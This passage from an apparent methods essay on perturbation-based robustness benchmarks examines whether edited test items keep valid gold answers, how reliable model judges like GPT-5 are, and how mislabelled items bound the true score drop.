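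If the item asks who designed the Velden Bridge, the earlier edit that moves the bridge's opening to 1937 passes Brittlebench's check but fails perturber's. The opposite can happen when a judge compares two versions of a multiple-choice question without seeing the options. "Which metal has a high melting point?" sounds much like "Which metal has the highest melting point?", but the first may have several correct options.

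Some of Tran's six inputs, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, are not questions, so Tran could not have asked about gold answers for all of them. The 74% also rests on at most 90 pairs, from 15 word-level edits and six inputs, and Tran presents the corpus as a small demonstration. The two studies used different judges, edits and texts, so the gap between 99.8% and 74% cannot be attributed solely to what the judges were asked. Asking one judge both questions about the same items would isolate that effect.

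Of the two questions, Brittlebench's is the right one for a test that reuses its answer key. Its judge's five failures involved edits such as splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" that connected two quantities. All five came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit, which make at most four combinations of benchmark and edit. Those combinations contain at most 400 items, so their failure rate was at least 1.25%, compared with 0.2% overall.

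### How far to trust a model judge

Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-5's verdicts agreed with their experts' on 94% of items, but this is limited reassurance because the experts must have rejected a much larger share of items than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 rejected only five items, 0.2% of the full sample, so nearly all the disagreements must be items that it accepted and the experts rejected. The experts labelled 840 items (35 for each of 24 combinations). Even if those included all five of GPT-5's rejections and the experts accepted them all, the experts must have rejected more than 5% of the 840. Romanou and colleagues do not report how many items the experts rejected.

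A judge that accepted every item would also have agreed with these experts about 94% of the time. When failures are rare, overall agreement is a weak test of whether a judge can find them. The share of the experts' rejections that the judge also rejected is a more useful measure, and given these numbers it must be small.

The experts are not necessarily right. They agreed with one another on 89% of items, so some of their rejections were close calls, and a strict reader may reject a question that most people could answer. But the judge is also likely to be lenient, because it was given the original alongside the damaged version, and "numbe r" is easy to read once you know it was "number". A strong model may also be able to read text that a person could not, whereas validity depends on what a careful human would accept.

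Using related models for different jobs adds another risk. GPT-5 was both a judge and a tested model in Brittlebench, and GPT-4o rated paraphrases it had written. A model that misses a change of meaning when writing a paraphrase may miss it again when grading. About 98% of human ratings of GPT-4o's paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5. Among paraphrases this uniformly good, GPT-4o's ranking matched the human one only moderately (a correlation of 0.45).

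Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, to guard against a judge that approves everything. A high acceptance rate is more informative if the text has changed. The measurement rules out near-copies, but a judge can still be wrong about a heavily edited text. Llama 3.3 70B accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems to ask for a reason instead of a name. As a control, Tran included edits that deliberately change the content, and the judge accepted 15% of them.

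Embedding similarity cannot establish whether the gold answer still holds either. Brittlebench's edited questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.962 to the originals. In Morris and colleagues' study, people agreed that the meaning was intact only when the minimum similarity was set at 0.98. The two numbers are not comparable because the studies used different encoders, and an average can also be high when the answer changed for a few items.

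### How wrong labels affect the score

Suppose that a share $e$ of the perturbed items has a wrong gold answer. Let $S$ be the measured score on the perturbed items and $T$ the score that a corrected key would give. Items with a right key count the same in both. On the others, the old key can make two kinds of mistake. Let $u$ be the share of all items on which the model is right but the key marks it wrong, and $v$ the share on which the model is wrong but the key marks it right. Then

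$$T = S + u - v, \qquad u + v \le e, \qquad \text{so} \quad |T - S| \le e$$

If a model scores 80% on the original items and 70% on the perturbed ones, but 6% of the perturbed items have wrong gold answers, its true score on the perturbed items is between 64% and 76%. The true drop is therefore between 4 and 16 points. It is 4 points if the model answered all the faulty items correctly and got no credit, and 16 points if it gave the outdated answer to all of them and got full credit. Both limits assume that the gold answers to the original items were right.

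If a perturbation changes the correct answer but the gold answer stays the same, a model that uses the changed fact is marked wrong, while an overstable model that repeats the old answer is marked right. The measured drop for the better model is therefore more likely to be too large than too small. If a fraction $e$ of the items are faulty in this way, the difference between two models' scores can be off by as much as $2e$. With 1% faulty items, two models whose scores differ by less than 2 points could be ranked in the wrong order.

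Sometimes the edit leaves no correct answer, and the tester may prefer to remove the item. In the example, removing such items leaves 94 out of 100. The model was marked correct on 70 of the 100, including between 0 and 6 of the removed items, so its score on the remaining items is between 68.1% (64 out of 94) and 74.5% (70 out of 94). The tester should compare this with the model's score on the original versions of the same 94 questions.

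### When a small error rate is harmless

Defenders of perturbation tests reply that a few invalid items cannot explain a large drop. By the bound, they are right when $e$ is estimated from a random sample of all the perturbed items and is much smaller than the drop. If 5% of the AddSent items were invalid, which is about the most that Jia and Liang's manual check allows, at least 34 points of the 39-point drop would still be real.

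The reply is much weaker for the small drops common with recent models. The next table applies the bound to three results from Brittlebench, first with the judge's failure rate of 0.2% and then with a rate of 6%, which is roughly what the experts' agreement with the judge implies.

| Model and edit | Measured drop (points) | True drop if $e$ = 0.2% | True drop if $e$ = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, typing errors | 9.3 | 9.1 to 9.5 | 3.3 to 15.3 |
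| Claude Opus 4.5, typing errors | 4.3 | 4.1 to 4.5 | −1.7 to 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, merged words | 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.1 | −4.1 to 7.9 |

GPT-5 loses accuracy under either rate, but under the higher rate the edits may not have harmed Claude's accuracy. The 6% is an average over four kinds of edit, and the rate for merged words is probably lower because they are usually easy to read. The limits are also extreme, since they assume the model was marked unfairly on every faulty item. Still, a claim about a 2-point drop depends on whether the judge or the experts were more accurate.

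Tran's preview has the same problem. Realistic typing errors lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on 1,172 science questions, a net loss of about 27 answers, so 27 faulty questions could account for all of it. Doubled spaces lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, a net loss of four answers. An extra space would not change a reader's answer, so $e$ is practically zero there, but the loss may be due to chance.

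A small audit cannot establish a very low error rate. If a random sample of $n$ items contains no wrong gold answers, the true error rate $e$ could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 100 items is therefore consistent with a 3% error rate, which is enough to explain a 3-point drop. To show that $e$ is below half a percent, a tester would have to read about 600 items without finding an error.

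The reply fails when the items were chosen because a model got them wrong. Suppose a model answered all 1,000 original questions correctly but is marked wrong on 40 of the perturbed versions, and 20 of the 1,000 perturbed questions have wrong gold answers. If those 20 are among the 40, half of the reported failures are false, although 98% of the test is sound. In general, if a share $e$ of all items has wrong gold answers and the model is marked wrong on a share $r$, up to $e/r$ of the failures can be invalid. Among the failures sampled from Wu and colleagues' back-translated passages, only 21% were genuine.

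Anyone who publishes a list of failures, or builds a benchmark from one, therefore needs to audit the failures themselves. A short list is easy to check by hand. Tran prints twelve questions that a model answered correctly before perturbation and incorrectly after. The Llama judge approved all twelve, but readers can check them without relying on the judge. "Whaft best describeSS skin?" still plainly asks about skin, so the model made a real mistake when it changed its answer from "flexible" to "brittle".
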